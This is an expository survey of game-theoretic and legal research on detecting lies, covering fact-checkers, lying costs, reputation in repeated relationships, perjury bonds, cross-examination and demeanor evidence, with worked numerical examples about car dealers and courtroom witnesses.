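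Adding a second fact-checker can reduce the share of claims that get a result, because each would rather the other did the checking. Suppose both care only about buyers and a check costs 0.15. Either one alone would check every claim and get a result for 80% of them. With two, there is an equilibrium in which each checks less and together they get results for only 44%. In two other equilibria, one checks every claim and the other checks none. If a check costs less than 0.04, both check every claim and together get results for 96%.

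Some field evidence suggests that fact-checking deters false claims. Levkun cites Nyhan and Reifler's experiment on US state legislators, which suggests that politicians are less likely to receive a negative rating when fact-checking visibly threatens their reputations. That threat is closer to a fine than to the penalty in Levkun's model, where a liar loses only the sale.

The effect can reverse when the sender is the one who commits. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan consider a large audience in which some members can check a public message more easily than others. As checking gets easier, the sender supplies less information.

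### When larger lies are easier to catch

In the models above, a tested lie is equally easy to expose whatever its size. Suppose instead that larger lies are easier to detect. As an illustration, let an owner gain one unit for each unit of exaggeration, x, and lose L if the detector catches him. The detector catches a lie of size x with probability kx². His expected payoff is

x − kLx².

He exaggerates until the last bit of exaggeration adds as much to his expected loss as to his gain, which happens at

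x = 1/(2kL).

With k = 1 and L = 2, he exaggerates by 0.25. The detector catches him one time in 16, and his expected loss of 0.125 is half of his gain. If k doubles, the detector is more sensitive but catches him only one time in 32, because he exaggerates by only 0.125.

No penalty makes this owner completely honest. The chance of detecting a very small lie is much smaller than the lie itself, so he always gains by exaggerating a little. A detection rate that rises with the size of the lie deters large lies, while a constant rate deters small ones. If the detector caught every lie with probability 0.1 and L were still 2, the expected penalty for any lie would be 0.2. An exaggeration of less than 0.2 wouldn't be worth the risk, but an owner who lied at all would lie as much as he could.

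For an intermediate exaggeration to be best, the detection rate must also rise faster than the size of the lie. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, give an example in which it rises only in proportion to the lie. A machine's owner says how long a job will take, and the customer looks in once, at a random moment near the promised finishing time. Suppose the owner promises 10 hours but the machine needs only 8, and the customer looks in between hour 6 and hour 14. The customer catches the lie by arriving between hours 8 and 10, a 25% chance. A lie of four hours would raise this to 50%, and larger lies are no riskier. If the penalty is fixed and each extra hour claimed brings the same gain, the owner would either be honest or lie as much as possible.

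### Inflated claims that fool few people

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik assumes that each further bit of exaggeration costs the sender more than the last. He notes that this could happen if the detection rate were constant and the penalty grew more than proportionally with the size of the lie. A fixed penalty and a rising detection rate, as in the illustration, give the same expected cost.

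His main example can be restated with the mechanic from the cheap-talk model, who wants 0.1 more work than the car needs. Suppose the mechanic now also loses the square of his exaggeration, in the same units as his other losses. A mechanic who finds 0.4 claims 0.5. The buyer knows how much mechanics exaggerate, so she orders 0.4. The lie gains him nothing, but if he had claimed 0.4, she would have inferred that he had found about 0.3.

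This can't continue to the top of the scale, because nobody can claim more than 1. Mechanics who find more than about 0.86 all claim 1, and the buyer orders 0.93 for each of them. Mechanics who find less also inflate their claims, but each claim reveals the exact finding. The mechanic at 0.86 is indifferent between claiming 1 and making a slightly smaller claim that reveals his finding, because claiming 1 gets him closer to the amount he wants but requires a larger lie. Kartik proves that some senders at the top always share a message, however much senders lose by lying, as long as the highest type loses least by telling the truth.

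If lying cost a quarter as much, the mechanic claiming 0.5 would have found only 0.21, and everyone who found more than 0.62 would claim 1. Claims approach the truth as the cost of lying rises. As it falls to zero, nearly everyone makes the highest claims, and any remaining information comes from imprecise statements, as in cheap talk.

The buyer could also avoid the problem by letting the mechanic do as much work as he liked. With cheap talk, this would be better for her. He would overshoot by only 0.1, so her loss would be 0.01, compared with about 0.031 in the two-word equilibrium. With the lying cost above, asking him is better because her loss is about 0.0002, all of it from mechanics who claim 1.

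This equilibrium survives when the sender can stay silent. The buyer treats silence as the lowest possible figure, as in the unravelling argument, so no sender gains by staying silent. Kartik also allows vague statements, and in one version he measures a lie by the distance from the truth to the nearest figure in the stated range. The buyer then assumes the lowest figure in the range, and the equilibrium again survives. When the sender always wants to seem as high a type as possible, the outcome moves from cheap talk that conveys nothing to full disclosure as the cost of lying increases.

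### Where the analogy with a lying cost fails

A detection rate can't rise above 1. In the illustration with k = 4, the detector catches every lie of 0.5 or more, so lying by 1 is no riskier than lying by 0.5. If L is only 0.4, the formula gives an exaggeration of about 0.31 and an expected gain of about 0.16. But an owner who exaggerates by 1 gains 0.6, even though the detector always catches him. In Kartik's model, the cost of lying keeps rising with the size of the lie, so extreme lies never become worthwhile.

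A more serious difference is that Kartik's sender bears the lying cost whatever the receiver thinks, unlike the senders in Balbuzanov's model and in Dziuda and Salas's. Suppose the buyer's reaction were the only penalty in the mechanic's case. She already knows that a claim of 0.5 means 0.4, so a flag on that claim would tell her nothing new. She would still order 0.4, the mechanic would lose nothing by being caught, and nothing would limit his exaggeration. Kartik's equilibrium therefore describes senders who face fines or audits, or who dislike lying. A detector alone wouldn't necessarily produce the same inflated but readable claims.

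The work that directly models size-dependent detection comes from mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for people with private information. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2018) gives the example of people who report their locations to a planner deciding where to put a facility. A GPS logger catches a false report with a probability that depends only on the distance between the true and reported locations. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) describes a seller who has more trouble telling buyers apart when they value its product similarly. The seller can charge higher prices to groups that value the product more, because a buyer who falsely claims to belong to a group with a lower price may fail the check and get nothing.

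In all of these models, the person setting the rules commits to them in advance. No published model of cheap talk appears to combine a detection rate that rises with the size of the lie and a receiver who is free to respond to a flag as she likes. Ball and Kattwinkel also object to treating the chance of passing a check as a fixed property of the lie, because that chance depends on which questions the seller asks or documents the seller demands.

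Caragiannis and colleagues show that if every lie has some chance of being caught, however small, a planner who can commit to a payment rule can achieve any outcome with truthful reports by promising large payments and withholding them from anyone caught lying. Most of their results assume a finite number of possible types, so even the smallest lie carries a definite risk of being caught. In the illustration above, by contrast, the owner could always find a lie small enough to be worth telling.

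They also examine rules that make large lies impossible but leave small ones undetectable. In two settings, one of them voting, these rules don't let the planner achieve any more with truthful reports. A known theorem shows that almost any voting rule with three or more candidates gives some voter a reason to misstate their preferences. Caragiannis and colleagues show that this holds even if a voter can lie only by swapping two neighbouring candidates in their ranking.

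## Repeated communication and a reputation for honesty

An owner who sells one car loses at most that sale when a detector flags his lie. A dealer who supplies a taxi company every month can also lose the company's future business. If that business is worth enough to him, the prospect of losing it deters him from lying as a fine would, but no contract or court is needed to enforce it.

### Future trust as a fine

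Suppose the dealer earns v each month while the company trusts his reports, and a lie would earn him an extra g in the month he tells it. The company drops him if its detector, which has detection rate q and false alarm rate r, ever flags a report. He values next month's earnings at δ times this month's, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

If he is always honest, the relationship survives each month with probability 1 − r. Its value to him is therefore V = v + δ(1 − r)V, which gives

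V = v / [1 − δ(1 − r)].

A lie reduces the chance of surviving the month from 1 − r to 1 − q. Honesty pays if the expected loss of future business is at least as large as the gain:

δ(q − r)V ≥ g.

With v = 1, g = 2, δ = 0.9, q = 0.5 and no false alarms, the relationship is worth 10. A lie reduces the dealer's expected future payoff by 4.5, which is more than the 2 he gains from lying, so he is honest. If the detector also flags one true report in ten, the relationship is worth 5.3 and a lie reduces his expected future payoff by 1.9, which is less than the gain, so he lies.

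False alarms are more harmful than missed lies here, whereas the two were equally harmful under the marketplace's fixed fines. If the detector missed another tenth of lies but had no false alarms, a lie would still cost the dealer 3.6. False alarms are worse because they make even an honest dealer expect to lose the company's business before long, so the dealer has less to lose by lying.

Dropping the dealer after every flag can also be harsher than necessary. With r = 0.05, a lie costs him 2.8. If the company dropped him after only 64% of flags, chosen by lottery, a lie would cost him 2, which is just enough, and the relationship would be worth 7.8 to him instead of 6.9. Under the mildest punishment that keeps him honest, his average monthly earnings are

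v − g × r/(q − r).

The discount factor doesn't appear in this formula. A milder punishment after each flag is enough to deter a more patient dealer, but he also minds punishment more, so he loses the same amount on average from false alarms.

Like the marketplace's fines, the punishment falls only on honest dealers, so the company and the dealer would both rather ignore a flag and continue. The company has reason to drop a flagged dealer only if both expect any later reports to be worthless.

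Some experimental evidence suggests that lasting relationships reduce lying. *Understanding dishonest behavior*, a University of Minnesota dissertation, reports that senders lied substantially less when they kept the same receiver than when they got a new one each time. The difference shrank when receivers could send feedback.

### Trust built up and spent

The company in this example knew what the dealer wanted, but in most economic models of reputation, the receiver is unsure whether the sender is honest by nature or only when it pays. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. A sender can show reliability only through his actions, so even one with bad motives may give accurate information for a while to gain trust and then exploit that trust. During the Second World War, German intelligence took over part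 of a Soviet spy network, the Red Orchestra, and kept sending Moscow some accurate reports so that Moscow would believe the false ones.

Suppose, for example, that 30 dealers in 100 are honest by nature and the other 70 are opportunists. Each dealer offers the company one car now and, later, a deal worth five times as much. In each deal, half of the cars are sound, and the company buys only if a claim of "sound" is at least two-thirds likely to be true. The company learns the condition of any car it buys.

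An honest dealer whose first car is faulty admits it. If every opportunist lied about the fault, the company would know that any dealer who admitted it was honest, so an opportunist could admit the fault and then cheat on the big deal. If every opportunist admitted the fault, the company would learn nothing from an admission and would refuse the big deal, so an opportunist would do better to lie at once.

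In equilibrium, 30 of the 70 opportunists admit the fault and 40 lie. Half of the dealers who admit a fault are therefore honest by nature, so their next claim of "sound" is exactly two-thirds likely to be true. The company accepts that claim one time in five, so an opportunist earns the same on average from building trust as from lying immediately.

If 60 dealers in 100 were honest by nature, the company would accept the big deal from anyone it hadn't caught lying. All 40 opportunists would then tell the truth about the first car and lie about the second whenever it was faulty, so a clean record wouldn't help the company distinguish honest dealers from opportunists.

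There is little evidence on this tactic. In an undergraduate project, *The art of deception*, Hu and Lim (2024) gave 1,023 participants 30 arithmetic problems under time pressure. Each problem had four possible answers, one of them highlighted. The highlighted answer was correct between 0% and 80% of the time. Participants accepted it more often when the highlighting was more accurate, but more accurate highlighting also left fewer chances to mislead them.

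To illustrate the trade-off, suppose participants accepted highlighted answers at a rate equal to the source's accuracy. A source with 80% accuracy would then mislead them about five times in 30 problems, and one with 50% accuracy seven or eight times. Because the experimenters set the accuracy, the results show that people trust a source more when it has a good record, but not that senders tell the truth in order to exploit that trust. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) describes a computational model, tested on data from an online experiment, in which a sender can build trust through consistent honesty for a later deception. The published summary gives no figures for how often people do this.

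### Honest mistakes and honest people who lie

In Sobel's setting, the receiver can learn a lot from a single false report if honest senders never make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended his model to people whose private information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. Because an honest forecast can also turn out wrong, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

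Suppose an honest guru's forecasts are right 80% of the time. An opportunist with equally good information reverses one forecast in ten to profit from the market's reaction, so hers are right 74% of the time. An investor who thinks a guru is equally likely to be either type should lower the probability that she is honest only to about 43% after a wrong forecast, and raise it to 52% after a correct one. If she is an opportunist, the investor would need roughly 280 forecasts to become 95% sure of it.

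A well-meaning sender may also lie to protect her reputation, a problem Morris (2001) analysed in *Political Correctness*. Suppose the taxi company hires an inspector. Half of all inspectors take commissions from dealers and always say "buy", and the other half want what is best for the company. If the well-meaning inspectors report honestly, "don't buy" proves that an inspector takes no commissions. After "buy", the company can be at most 50% sure that she takes none, even if the car turns out to be sound.

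An inspector who expects to advise the company on a much larger purchase later may therefore reject a sound car now so that the company will believe her then. If every well-meaning inspector did this, the company could learn from the first recommendation whether an inspector took commissions, but not whether the car was sound.

### Why reputations fade

False alarms also limit how long a reputation can last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that if receivers observe a sender's behavior imperfectly, he can't permanently keep a reputation for behavior that goes against his interests in a single encounter.

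Suppose the taxi company is 90% sure that the dealer is honest by nature and believes that an opportunist would lie in one report out of 20. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the detector flags 10% of an honest dealer's reports and 12% of an opportunist's. One flag lowers the company's confidence that the dealer is honest only from 90% to about 88%. An occasional lie therefore does little harm to the opportunist's reputation, so he tells some. Over a long record, the company can distinguish a flag rate of 12% from one of 10%.

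The opportunistic dealer can't solve this by giving up lying altogether. If the company expected even an opportunist to be honest, it could learn nothing from a flag about which kind of dealer he was. Its trust would no longer depend on flags, so he would have no reason to stay honest. This argument covers equilibria in which behavior depends only on the dealer's current reputation. Cripps and colleagues extend the result to every Nash equilibrium, including those in which the company's response depends on the whole record.

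Their theorem might seem to contradict an earlier result by Fudenberg and Levine, which guarantees a patient sender a high average payoff if he might be honest by nature. In one example, a trusted sender earns 2 by telling the truth and 3 by lying. If receivers know that he is an opportunist, the most he can average is

2 − r/(q − r),

which has the same form as the dealer's earnings above and equals 1.75 with q = 0.5 and r = 0.1. If he might be honest by nature, he can average nearly 2 when he is patient enough. The two results are compatible because trust can last long enough to account for almost all of a patient sender's payoff, and still disappear eventually.

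Even after an opportunist has lost his reputation and the company knows what he is, the threat of losing its business can keep him honest some of the time. But Cripps and colleagues also show that, under a further technical assumption, trust almost certainly ends for good in some equilibria.

Their theorem requires flags to be informative and every record to be possible whether the sender lies or not. The second condition fails if the detector never flags a true statement. A single flag would then expose an opportunist, and the fear of exposure could keep him honest forever, even if the detector missed many lies. The theorem also assumes that the sender's nature never changes. If the dealership might hire a new manager at any time, the company can never be certain whom it is dealing with, and a reputation can last. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of long-run reputation should include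 such changes. Their follow-up paper, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), covers the case where the sender can't observe his own reputation.

### Whether a record can replace commitment

Min and Ederer's dealer needed an auditor to hold him to his labelling rule. A published record of his past accuracy might replace the auditor. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies a long-lived sender who faces a series of short-lived receivers and whose only source of credibility is concern for his future. It finds that patience gives him the same average payoff as commitment only if receivers monitor him perfectly and his best policy is partitional, meaning that he always sends the same message in the same state.

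Rough reports such as the mechanic's "minor" and "major" meet the second condition. The dealer's rule does not, because it labels half of the faulty cars "sound" and the other half "faulty". When buyers later discover that a car labelled "sound" was faulty, they can't tell whether the dealer followed his rule. If they never punish such lies, he will tell more of them, and if they sometimes do, he loses sales even when he has followed the rule.

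The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, shows that a record can support the commitment outcome without costly punishment if it contains only coarse summary statistics, as online ratings often do. Suppose a review site checks the dealer's 90 cars and announces only whether he lied about more than 30 of them. He then has a quota of 30 lies and no reason to exceed it. Buyers who don't know how much of the quota remains give each "sound" label an even chance of being true, as they did under the published rule. If the site posted every result immediately, buyers could see when he had many lies left, and would stop buying.

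This helps the dealer but not the buyers, because the record reproduces the original rule, which did not benefit them.

A dealer can also gain when buyers are unsure what kind of dealer he is. According to *Marginal Reputation* (2024), standard results guarantee a patient sender at least his commitment payoff if he might be the kind who always follows the best rule, and if receivers see both his past messages and the true states. But a reputation for following the dealer's rule would still fade. Cripps and colleagues note that their theorem applies even under perfect monitoring when the rule involves chance, because individual choices don't reveal whether the sender is following it. *Marginal Reputation* studies receivers who see past messages but not past states. Such buyers could count how often the dealer said "sound" but couldn't check whether it was true.

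In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei 2020), receivers are unsure how much the sender dislikes lying. If the strongest dislike they consider possible is almost as large as the gain from a lie, every kind of sender can do nearly as well as under commitment. But if they think the sender may dislike lying too much ever to do it, every kind of sender who would lie gets a lower payoff.

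### Liars who forget what they said

These records all come from comparing a sender's statements with the truth, but an investigator who doesn't know the truth can still compare a suspect's statements with one another. In *Communication with forgetful liars* (Jehiel, 2021), a liar remembers that he lied but not what he said. When asked again, he assumes that the probability that he told a particular lie equals how often liars tell it, as a share of all their lies.

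Suppose a car's condition is a whole number from 1 to 100, and the buyer pays a price equal to the condition she expects. She asks the owner about the condition by phone and again when she views the car, and pays almost nothing if his answers differ. An honest owner gives the same answer twice. If the usual lie is "100", a liar who said "100" will say it again. But an owner who tried a less suspicious lie, such as "60", would later forget it, assume he had said "100", and contradict himself.

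The liars therefore all have to make the same claim, which makes the claim worth much less. In this example, whose numbers are new, only the owners of cars from 1 to 13 lie. The buyer can't distinguish them from the owner of a perfect car, so she pays them all the average value, about 13.6. The owner of a 14 gets more by telling the truth. With 10,000 possible conditions instead of 100, only about 1.4% of owners would lie.

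Liars in Dziuda and Salas's model never have to repeat a claim, so they don't face this limit. Jehiel identifies when repeated questioning almost surely reveals the full truth and when more than one lie can persist.

Nobody contradicts himself in the example, so a buyer who counted contradictions would wrongly conclude that the second question was useless. Jehiel uses the model to explain why criminal investigators make suspects tell their stories several times. The tactic works less well against a suspect who has written his story down, and it can make an honest suspect look like a liar if his memory has changed between interviews.

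## Witnesses and opposed advocates in court

A suspect who tells a consistent story through several interviews may have to repeat it in court. If he lies there, the other side's lawyer may expose the lie in time to affect the verdict, or evidence may turn up later and lead to a prosecution for perjury. Neither is certain, so a trial works like an imperfect lie detector, with the witness as sender and the judge or jury as receiver. Unlike most of the models so far, a trial has two senders, who want opposite verdicts.

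### The risk of a perjury conviction

A perjury law deters a lie if the chance of conviction times the penalty is at least as large as the witness's gain. Suppose a witness would gain $10,000 by lying and thinks a prison sentence would be as bad as losing $1 million. A 1% chance of conviction is then enough to deter him.

In the United States, federal law allows up to five years in prison for perjury. According to *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts* (Cooter and Emons, 2000), prosecutors have to prove that the testimony was false, that the witness gave it in court, that it was relevant to the case, and that the witness didn't believe it.

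US courts also interpret "false" narrowly. A statement that is literally true but misleading is not perjury, so in Sobel's terms the law punishes lying but not deception. A lawyer who wants to catch a witness in perjury must first get him to make a precise statement that is false on its own.

These requirements protect honest witnesses. Cooter and Emons could not find any prosecution of a witness who had no stake in the case. But the requirements also protect liars. According to a newspaper report that Cooter and Emons cite, federal prosecutors brought 87 perjury cases out of nearly 50,000 criminal cases in 1997. In 1956 and 1957 together, they had brought 161 out of 56,859. A search of computer records found only 25 federal prosecutions in 1998 for perjury in civil cases.

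These figures are old, and they don't show how likely a liar is to be prosecuted, because nobody knows how many witnesses lie. But if one criminal case in five had involved a lie under oath, prosecutors in 1997 would have charged fewer than 1% of the liars, even without counting lies in civil trials. At that rate, the witness in the example would have gained by lying.

Cooter and Emons say that slanted testimony is endemic. Their most striking evidence comes from a Chicago polygraph laboratory, whose examiners concluded that 93% of the people they tested in 312 disputed paternity cases had lied in some respect about their sexual relationship. This is weak evidence about witnesses in general because the cases were all disputes about sex. The examiners also relied on the polygraph to decide who had lied, so they would have counted any truthful people it wrongly flagged as liars.

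Prosecutors also choose their cases for reasons other than the harm a lie did. They could not convict Alger Hiss of spying for the Soviet Union, for example, so they convicted him of perjury. The victim of a lie can rarely sue instead. American and British courts don't allow claims for damages over false testimony, partly because the threat of a lawsuit might discourage honest witnesses.

### A bond that the witness can lose

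Cooter and Emons propose that witnesses post a bond and forfeit it if later evidence contradicts their testimony. Unlike a standard perjury penalty, the bond would depend on how much the witness gains from the testimony and how likely it is to be contradicted. It would also be larger for a witness who claims to be certain.

One of Cooter and Emons's examples is an employee who has to say whether her boss attended a cartel's secret meeting. Suppose she is two-thirds sure that he did. She gains if the court believes he wasn't there, and she also gains by sounding certain. The table applies their figures to her case, assuming the truth always comes out later.

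| Her testimony | Her gain | Bond | Chance of losing it | Gain minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He wasn't there, I'm certain" | 17 | 33 | 2 in 3 | −5 |
| "He was there, I'm certain" | 11 | 18 | 1 in 3 | 5 |
| "I think he wasn't there" | 7 | 3 | 2 in 3 | 5 |
| "I think he was there" | 5 | 0 | 1 in 3 | 5 |

The last answer is truthful, and no other answer earns her more. Slightly larger bonds on the other three answers would make the truthful one strictly better. The same bonds work for an employee who is two-thirds sure that her boss wasn't there. She earns 6 on average by saying so and can't earn more by claiming to be certain.

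The bonds have to be much larger if the truth often stays hidden. If it came out in only one case in five, the employee would need a bond of 165 instead of 33 to claim with certainty that her boss wasn't there. Many witnesses couldn't afford a bond that large.

A witness forfeits the bond for being wrong, whether or not she lied. Nobody has to prove what she believed, but honest witnesses sometimes pay for their mistakes. Cooter and Emons reply that the expected loss never exceeds what a witness gains by testifying, and that a witness with no stake in the case would post nothing. But some witnesses would gain by lying and lose by telling the truth. They testify and slant their evidence under perjury law, whereas with bonds they would stay away unless the court could compel them to appear.

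Cooter and Emons would find the right size for a bond by letting the opposing side request one and pay a fair price for it. A bond of 3 that the witness has a one-in-three chance of losing would cost 1. The opposing side would pay the court, because paying the witness would cancel her expected loss and remove her reason to be honest. But both sides would then be better off with a private deal that left the court out, and Cooter and Emons don't solve this problem. The opposing side might also demand a huge bond to put the witness at a disadvantage, so Cooter and Emons would have the court distrust a witness only if she refuses a bond of reasonable size.

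Some testimony is too vague to disprove. An economist who says that a company's market share is below 20% can always defend the figure by arguing about what counts as the market. Cooter and Emons suggest asking instead whether at least half of the industrial economists at major universities would agree, given the same evidence.

Harper and Bambauer (2026), in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)*, report on a Boston conference on "truth guarantees". They point out that a guarantee can signal quality, as it did for the sellers in Grossman's model.

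### What cross-examination can expose

A perjury trial comes too late to change the verdict in the original case, but cross-examination can expose a lie while the court is still deciding. After a witness testifies, the opposing lawyer questions her and looks for contradictions within her story or between it and other evidence.

If a witness says that she was at home at nine and a parking receipt puts her across town, the receipt is evidence about where she was. If she instead contradicts herself, saying first that she left at nine and later that she left at ten, the court learns that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, or whether she lied or misremembered. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that cross-examination mainly aims to give the court reasons to doubt the testimony, rather than new evidence about the events.

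A witness who does badly can also lose her reputation, especially if the judge criticises her. This matters most to expert witnesses, who hope to be hired again.

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". But Fluet and Lanzi (2026) point out in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* that he soon added that it can also make the truth look like falsehood. The cross-examiner wants the witness to look like a liar whether or not she is one, so he has no reason to keep false alarms low, unlike a designer who wants an accurate detector.

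### Watching the witness

Courts also expect judges and jurors to detect lies by watching the witness's demeanor, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and hesitation. According to *Unmasking Demeanor* (Simon-Kerr, 2020), this expectation appears throughout American law. Congress lists demeanor first among the factors immigration judges may consider when deciding whether to believe an applicant. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of a witness, largely because the appeal judges didn't see the witness testify.

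The belief affects what witnesses may wear. One federal appeals court allowed a witness to testify in a wig and false moustache, partly because jurors could still see his eyes and his reactions to questions. A Texas court reversed a conviction after a witness testified with a jacket fastened over his mouth and jaw.

Simon-Kerr argues that reading demeanor has no scientific basis, and laboratory experiments suggest that most people spot lies only slightly better than chance. Suppose a juror distrusts 55% of liars and 45% of honest witnesses. If a witness was initially as likely to be lying as honest, the juror's distrust should raise the chance that the witness is lying only from 50% to 55%. Jurors who believe that demeanor reveals character will probably give it far more weight than that.

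Some honest witnesses are also more likely to be distrusted than others. Simon-Kerr says that people compare a witness with their own idea of how an honest person looks and sounds, and that this idea varies between cultures. Witnesses therefore have to look and sound honest, which a well-rehearsed liar may do better than a nervous person telling the truth. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when courts were requiring masks, she thought that covering witnesses' faces might improve verdicts. Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* likewise finds little scientific support for objecting to masked witnesses and mentions research suggesting that covered faces might make lies easier to detect.

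Jurors may use demeanor to judge even people who have made no statement. Justia Verdict's *SCOTUS Should Revisit Demeanor's Role in the Courtroom* (2022) describes the 2020 trial in Massachusetts of Carlos Ruiz and Yaritza Munoz-Delacruz, who shared an apartment where police had found evidence of heroin trafficking. Neither testified. The jurors asked whether they could consider the defendants' body language, and the judge said that it wasn't evidence but that they could consider what they had observed. They convicted Ruiz and acquitted Munoz-Delacruz. The verdicts don't prove that body language decided the case, but the jurors could not have used it to detect lies in testimony the defendants never gave.

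Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr (2025), in *Judging Demeanor*, propose a new rule of evidence that would treat a defendant's demeanor as risky, much as courts already treat a criminal record. They argue that demeanor invites jurors to convict people who "look like criminals". Leonetti (2023), in *The Myth of the Appropriate Response to Trauma*, also concludes that demeanor's intuitive appeal doesn't justify letting jurors consider it.

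### When two sides contradict each other

A court can learn more from the same detector when two people with opposite interests testify. The calculation below doesn't come from a published model.

Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant disagree about whether a traffic light was red or green. The plaintiff always says "red" and the defendant always says "green", so exactly one of them is lying. If the detector has no false alarms, it flags the liar with probability q, and when it does, the court learns the color of the light. If only the defendant had testified, a flag would have proved that the light was red, but nothing could have proved that it was green.

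When the two sides always contradict each other, a lie detector has the same effect as Min and Ederer's state detector. Neither side can weaken the detector by lying more or less often, because a side that doesn't contradict its opponent concedes the point.

Suppose that the detector flags 60% of lies and 10% of true statements, and that its mistakes about one side are independent of its mistakes about the other.

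| Who is flagged | Chance if the defendant is lying | Chance if the plaintiff is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant only | 54% | 4% |
| Plaintiff only | 4% | 54% |
| Both | 6% | 6% |
| Neither | 36% | 36% |

A flag on the defendant alone is 13.5 times as likely if he is lying as if he is telling the truth. The court should multiply its earlier odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. If only the defendant had testified, the ratio for a flag would have been 0.6/0.1, or 6.

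The stronger evidence doesn't always lead to better verdicts. If red and green are equally likely and the court picks the more probable color, it is right 75% of the time whether it hears one side or both. With one witness, the court learns something whether or not the detector flags the testimony, but with two it learns nothing in the 42% of cases in which the detector flags both or neither.

The second witness helps when the court needs to be more certain. Suppose it has to be 90% sure before finding against the defendant. If he is the only witness and the detector flags him, the court is 86% sure that he is lying, which is not enough. If both sides have testified and the detector flags only him, the court is 93% sure.

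The two flags also have to be separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the court's only evidence is a traffic camera record showing a green light. The record contradicts the plaintiff and supports the defendant, but if it is wrong about one of them, it is wrong about both. The court should count it once, so the higher ratio doesn't apply.

The calculation also fails when both sides may be lying. Suppose the light was equally likely to have been red, amber or green, and the two sides still say "red" and "green". If the detector flags only the defendant, the court can now be only 66% sure that the light was red. There is a 29% chance that it was amber and the detector missed the plaintiff's lie. In disputes about the amount of damages, the true figure may fall between the two claims in nearly every case. Both sides are then nearly always lying, and the court learns almost nothing about the amount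 from the flags.

### Exaggerating the damages

Competition can help in another way when both sides exaggerate. In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* (2009), Emons and Fluet study a plaintiff and a defendant who both know the true damages and can pay to distort the evidence. Larger distortions cost disproportionately more, for example because expert witnesses charge more for larger exaggerations. The model has no lie detector. As in Kartik's model, the cost comes from telling the lie, and the receiver corrects for the usual exaggeration.

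Suppose the true damages are $100,000, exaggerating by $10,000 costs $5,000, and doubling an exaggeration quadruples its cost. If only the plaintiff testifies, he claims $110,000 and the judge subtracts $10,000. Each dollar the plaintiff cut from his claim would reduce the award by a dollar.

If both sides testify, the plaintiff claims $105,000, the defendant claims $95,000, and the judge takes the average. An extra dollar of exaggeration now changes the award by only 50 cents, so each side exaggerates half as much. Together they spend $2,500 on exaggeration, compared with $5,000 when the plaintiff testifies alone.

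The judge awards the correct amount in both cases, so competition here reduces spending but doesn't improve accuracy. Each side also has to pay just to present its case. If that costs more than $2,500 per side, hearing only one side is cheaper. If an accurate award isn't worth the expense, the judge should hear neither side and award the average for such cases.

The result depends on how the judge responds to unexpected claims. If the two figures are not $10,000 apart, he assumes that one side has departed from its usual exaggeration and that it is equally likely to be either side. He therefore gives the two claims equal weight.

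The judge could also commit to ignoring some reports. If he read only half of them, each side would exaggerate half as much and spend a quarter as much on it, but he would have to award the average whenever he didn't read the reports. Emons and Fluet show that committing to ignore some reports is worthwhile when accuracy is not too valuable.

Exaggeration can disappear if the defendant has time to respond to the plaintiff's claim. In one equilibrium, an inflated claim leads the defendant to understate the damages in return, so the plaintiff gains nothing by inflating it and both sides tell the truth. But the equilibrium with exaggeration still exists, and Emons and Fluet say it is unclear why the parties would end up in the honest one.

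A stricter judge could punish both sides whenever their figures differed. Both know the true amount, so they could avoid the penalty by reporting it. Emons and Fluet leave this penalty out of their model because perjury cases are rare in practice.

### Who decides which witnesses to hear

In these examples, the judge decides who testifies, a power usually associated with inquisitorial systems. In a purely adversarial system, the parties decide. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) compares the two systems, first for parties who can stay silent but can't distort the evidence.

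Suppose damages average $100,000 and testifying costs $10,000. In the adversarial system, the plaintiff testifies if the true damages are at least $110,000, and the defendant testifies if they are at most $90,000. In between, both stay silent and the judge awards $100,000. They never both testify, because one true statement is enough to establish the damages.

An inquisitorial judge has to decide whether to hear a party before he knows whether the case is unusual, so he either pays for testimony in every case or guesses in every case. In the adversarial system, the parties testify only when the average would be badly wrong, which makes that system better when accuracy is moderately valuable. If damages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20,000, this holds when knowing the true figure is worth between about $6,400 and $124,000 per case to society. This range is a new calculation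 from the model's formulas. Below it, the judge should hear nobody, and above it, he should hear one party in every case.

When the parties can exaggerate, the comparison is similar as long as they don't spend too much on exaggerating. But if exaggerating costs a lot and presenting a case costs little, the inquisitorial system is better however much accuracy is worth. The judge can order both sides to testify, which makes each exaggerate less, whereas parties who decide for themselves never both testify.

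### Cross-examination by someone who wants to win

Fluet and Lanzi study lawyers who can hide evidence but can't falsify it. In their main numerical example, the plaintiff and the defendant are equally likely to be in the right. There is always one document, which favors the side that is in the right 70% of the time. In half of all disputes there is also a second document that proves who is right. Both sides spend money looking for the evidence, and the plaintiff loses if nobody submits any.

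A plaintiff who finds a first document that helps his case and a second that hurts it submits only the first. If the defendant has found the second document, he produces it and wins. Otherwise, the defendant's lawyer can cross-examine the plaintiff to suggest that he is hiding something. The "lie" here is an omission, so the plaintiff can be caught deceiving the court even when every statement he makes is true.

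In one example, 302 plaintiffs have submitted only a favorable first document, and the defendants have produced nothing. Of these plaintiffs, 52 are hiding the second document, and all of them deserve to lose. The other 250 have nothing to hide, but 75 of them also deserve to lose, because the first document is sometimes misleading. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all 302 plaintiffs and is right about 175.

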